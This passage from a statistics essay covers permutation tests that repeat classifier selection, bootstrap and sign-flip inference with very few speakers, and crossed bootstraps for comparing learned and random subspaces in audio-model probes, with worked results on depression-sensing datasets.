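4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled AUROCs at least as high as the real one)/(B + 1).

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' test for identity confounding shuffles labels in the same way but splits the recordings at random. With a split by person, the scores from shuffled labels centre on chance, and their spread shows how far a useless classifier's score can fall from 0.5.

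The division into folds belongs in step 3 because researchers often use the labels to give every fold a similar share of patients. An earlier version of Alve's analysis kept the folds built from the real labels. The average shuffled AUROC for the wrist data was then 0.471, which made the real score look more unusual than it was. Rebuilding the folds for each shuffle raised the average to 0.499. (The paper's table has 0.490.)

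The choice between classifiers matters more. If eight independent classifiers each have a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A permutation test that shuffles labels only for the best classifier ignores how that classifier was selected. Alve simulated 40 participants with no effect and compared this shortcut with repeating the selection in every permutation.

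| Number of candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, only the winner rerun | 6.7% | 10.0% | 24.0% |
| False alarms, search repeated | 6.7% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| AUROC exceeded by 5% of shuffles, only the winner rerun | 0.677 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUROC exceeded by 5% of shuffles, search repeated | 0.677 | 0.715 | 0.719 |

Each rate comes from 25 to 30 datasets, so 24.0% against 4.0% is six false alarms against one. If the true rate were 5%, six or more false alarms in 25 datasets would happen only about 0.1% of the time, which is convincing evidence that the rate is inflated. The size of the inflation is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 24.0% rate runs from about 9% to 45%.

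Repeating the search with eight candidates raised the average shuffled score from 0.479 to 0.557, and it isn't clear why. A choice made entirely within the training folds shouldn't, on average, raise the score on held-out people. The wrist data showed a similar rise, and there Alve could not rule out that pooling scores from different kinds of classifier distorts the AUROC. The test doesn't depend on explaining the rise, because any such distortion affects the real and shuffled scores alike.

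A permutation test for a probe would likewise have to repeat every choice that used labels, such as the number of directions or the strength of the penalty on large weights. In Peng and Nuchged's comparison of subspaces, those choices would include the layer.

### Two groups of participants

Alve applied the permutation test to two public datasets. Depresjon has wrist-movement recordings from patients with depression and from healthy people. StudentLife has smartphone data from a class of students over one term, and students who scored at least 10 on a depression questionnaire count as positive. Each window covers seven days, and a participant's score is the average over their windows.

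| | Depresjon | StudentLife |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (positive) | 55 (23) | 38 (7) |
| Windows | 788 | 1,938 |
| AUROC | 0.928 | 0.636 |
| 95% interval, participant bootstrap | 0.851–0.980 | 0.388–0.858 |
| Permutations | 201 | 57 |
| Shuffled AUROCs at least as high | 0 | 9 |
| p-value | 0.005 | 0.17 |

StudentLife has more than twice as many windows but much weaker evidence, since only seven of its participants are positive.

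Both p-values are for a single classifier that Alve specified in advance, so there was no search to repeat. For the version that chooses among eight candidates, Alve ran only 23 permutations on Depresjon. None reached the real score, which gives p = 1/24 (0.042), the lowest p-value possible with 23 permutations. The preprint's main recommendation is therefore better supported by its simulation than by its real data, where repeating the search made no difference to the p-value.

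The Depresjon result is strong evidence that wrist movement is associated with being a patient, but the association may not come from depression. Five of the 23 patients were in hospital, where the ward's routine could have shaped their activity. Alve reran the whole analysis without them, including the permutations, and got an AUROC of 0.927 (p = 0.009). The patients also recorded fewer days than the healthy people, an average of 17.1 compared with 22.7. Matching on recording length gave an AUROC of 0.890, but the permutation test for that analysis was not complete.

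Alve says the StudentLife test has sufficient resolution because 57 permutations allow p-values as low as 0.017. But sufficient resolution doesn't guarantee power, and the test could easily have missed a moderate real effect. The shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.482, with a standard deviation of 0.150, so the real AUROC would have had to reach roughly 0.73 to be significant at the 5% level.

The result also depends on which participants happened to be in which fold. Six other divisions gave a median AUROC of 0.712, with most values between 0.62 and 0.80. The score of 0.636 is near the bottom of that range, and a different division might well have given a significant result. Trying several divisions and reporting the best would be another unrecorded search. It is sounder to average the score over many divisions and do the same in every permutation.

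### With only five speakers

Peng and Nuchged correctly computed their intervals by resampling whole speakers. They drew 2,000 resamples, but five speakers allow only 126 distinct ones when speakers can repeat and order doesn't matter. Drawing more resamples can't add information about other speakers.

Suppose the difference in accuracy between two subspaces is positive for all five speakers. Every bootstrap resample then has a positive average, so the interval excludes zero. If there were no true difference and positive and negative values were equally likely, all five speakers would still agree in sign with probability 2/2⁵, or 6.25%. The actual error rate is therefore above 6.25%, even when the nominal rate is 5%. For five normally distributed values, Hesterberg reports that the interval misses the true value 7.7% of the time on each side, or about 15% in total.

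The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Its standard error is too small by a factor of √(4/5), or 0.894, and it does not account for the uncertainty in estimating spread from only five values, which narrows it by a further factor of 0.706. Correcting for both makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide. On VESUS, the four intervals for the native readout's lead that excluded zero still do so after this correction.

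The correction assumes that the differences between speakers are roughly normal, which five values can't establish. A sign-flip test needs only the weaker assumption that, without a true effect, each speaker's difference is distributed symmetrically around zero. Differences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points average 4. Of the 32 ways to assign their signs, only all positive and all negative give an average at least that far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with five speakers. With six, the smallest is 0.031. A t-test on the same five differences gives p = 0.005, which is lower because the t-test assumes normality.

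Economists have studied the same problem with states or firms in place of speakers, and more sophisticated methods have not removed it. The cluster wild bootstrap is a popular method for few groups, but according to the review *Randomization Inference* (2024), it appears to be valid with a fixed, small number of groups only under rather restrictive conditions on how similar the groups are. In the simulations of *Cluster-Robust Bootstrap Inference in Quantile Regression Models* (2014), standard errors calculated from a formula worked well with many small groups and low correlation within groups, but led to far too many false alarms as that correlation rose.

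*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports that common tests tend to give far too many false alarms when either the treated or the untreated groups are few, even if there are many of the other kind. By analogy, StudentLife's bootstrap interval is less reliable than its total of 38 participants suggests, because only seven are positive.

Rotating the held-out speakers, as Peng and Nuchged did for the full-state probes, would bring all ten VESUS speakers into the test. But the folds would then share training data, which is one of the problems with the participant bootstrap. Peng and Nuchged also checked that the average loss between the full-state probe and the model's answer still split into the same two positive parts when any one speaker was removed. No single speaker was responsible for that result, but this check doesn't provide an error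 rate.

### Combining random subspaces and speakers

The difference between a learned subspace and random ones has two sources of uncertainty, because other random draws or other speakers would have given a different result. Let D(r, s) be the learned subspace's accuracy for speaker s minus the accuracy of random subspace r for the same speaker. With R draws and S speakers, the variance of the average difference is

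σ²_draw/R + σ²_speaker/S + σ²_rest/(RS).

The last term covers differences specific to one combination of draw and speaker, including noise from the limited number of clips. Adding more draws shrinks the first and last terms but not the speaker term.

Peng and Nuchged treat the 20 random draws as fixed in their reported intervals, but the combined uncertainty for Kimi-Audio on VESUS can be roughly estimated from their published figures. Accuracy varied between random subspaces with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the average of 20 has a standard error of 3.4/√20 = 0.8 points. The standard error from speakers is calculated from the width of the published interval, corrected for the factor of 0.894. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. All values below are in percentage points.

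| Difference | Estimate | Standard error, speakers | Standard error, draws | Combined | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected minus random | 19.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 11 to 27 |
| Native minus random | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 to 5.7 |

The intervals use a t distribution, with degrees of freedom that depend on which source of uncertainty is largest. The choice of draws hardly matters for the selected subspace. For the native readout, the draws contribute more uncertainty than the speakers, and the published interval of 2.6 to 4.7 is about half as wide as it should be. An easy fix would be to use 200 draws, which would lower their standard error to 0.24 points. Reducing the uncertainty from speakers would require recording more people.

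A crossed bootstrap handles both sources without a formula.

1. Fill a table with D(r, s) for every draw and every speaker.
2. Resample the draws with replacement and, separately, the speakers with replacement. Use the same resampled speakers for all draws and for the learned subspace.
3. Average the table over the resampled draws and speakers, counting repeats.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

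*The MultiBERTs* (2021) used this approach for models trained from different random starting points, with test examples in place of speakers. It resampled both the starting points and the test examples, and applied the same resamples to both models in a paired comparison. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no exact bootstrap exists for such crossed data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) reports that resampling the two factors independently overstates the variance, usually mildly.

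With few speakers, the interval can still be too narrow. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated a crossed bootstrap over training runs and test items. When differences between runs dominated, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 83.5% of the time with two runs, and 94 or 95% of the time with five to eight. When scores were more similar across runs, coverage was still only 89.7% at five runs. When variation specific to one combination of run and item dominated, coverage was 98 to 100%, because the bootstrap counts that variation about three times. Resampling only the items gave about 53% coverage when runs differed strongly, regardless of the number of runs. For subspaces, speakers are usually the scarce units, so resampling only the draws would be the equivalent mistake.

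*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026), a study of text labelling with few training runs, accepts a claim only if a crossed bootstrap and a t interval agree. The same rule would suit a comparison of subspaces, with the t interval computed from each speaker's average difference. *Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) reports the uncertainty from training runs and from test examples separately and does not combine them. Separate intervals are also informative, as long as readers don't mistake the narrower one for the total uncertainty.

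None of these intervals accounts for the choice of training speakers, which determines the learned subspace. Repeating the split and relearning the subspace each time would show how much the results depend on that choice. The ten VESUS speakers can be divided into training and test halves in 252 ways, but every division reuses the same ten people, so the spread between divisions can't replace recordings of new speakers.
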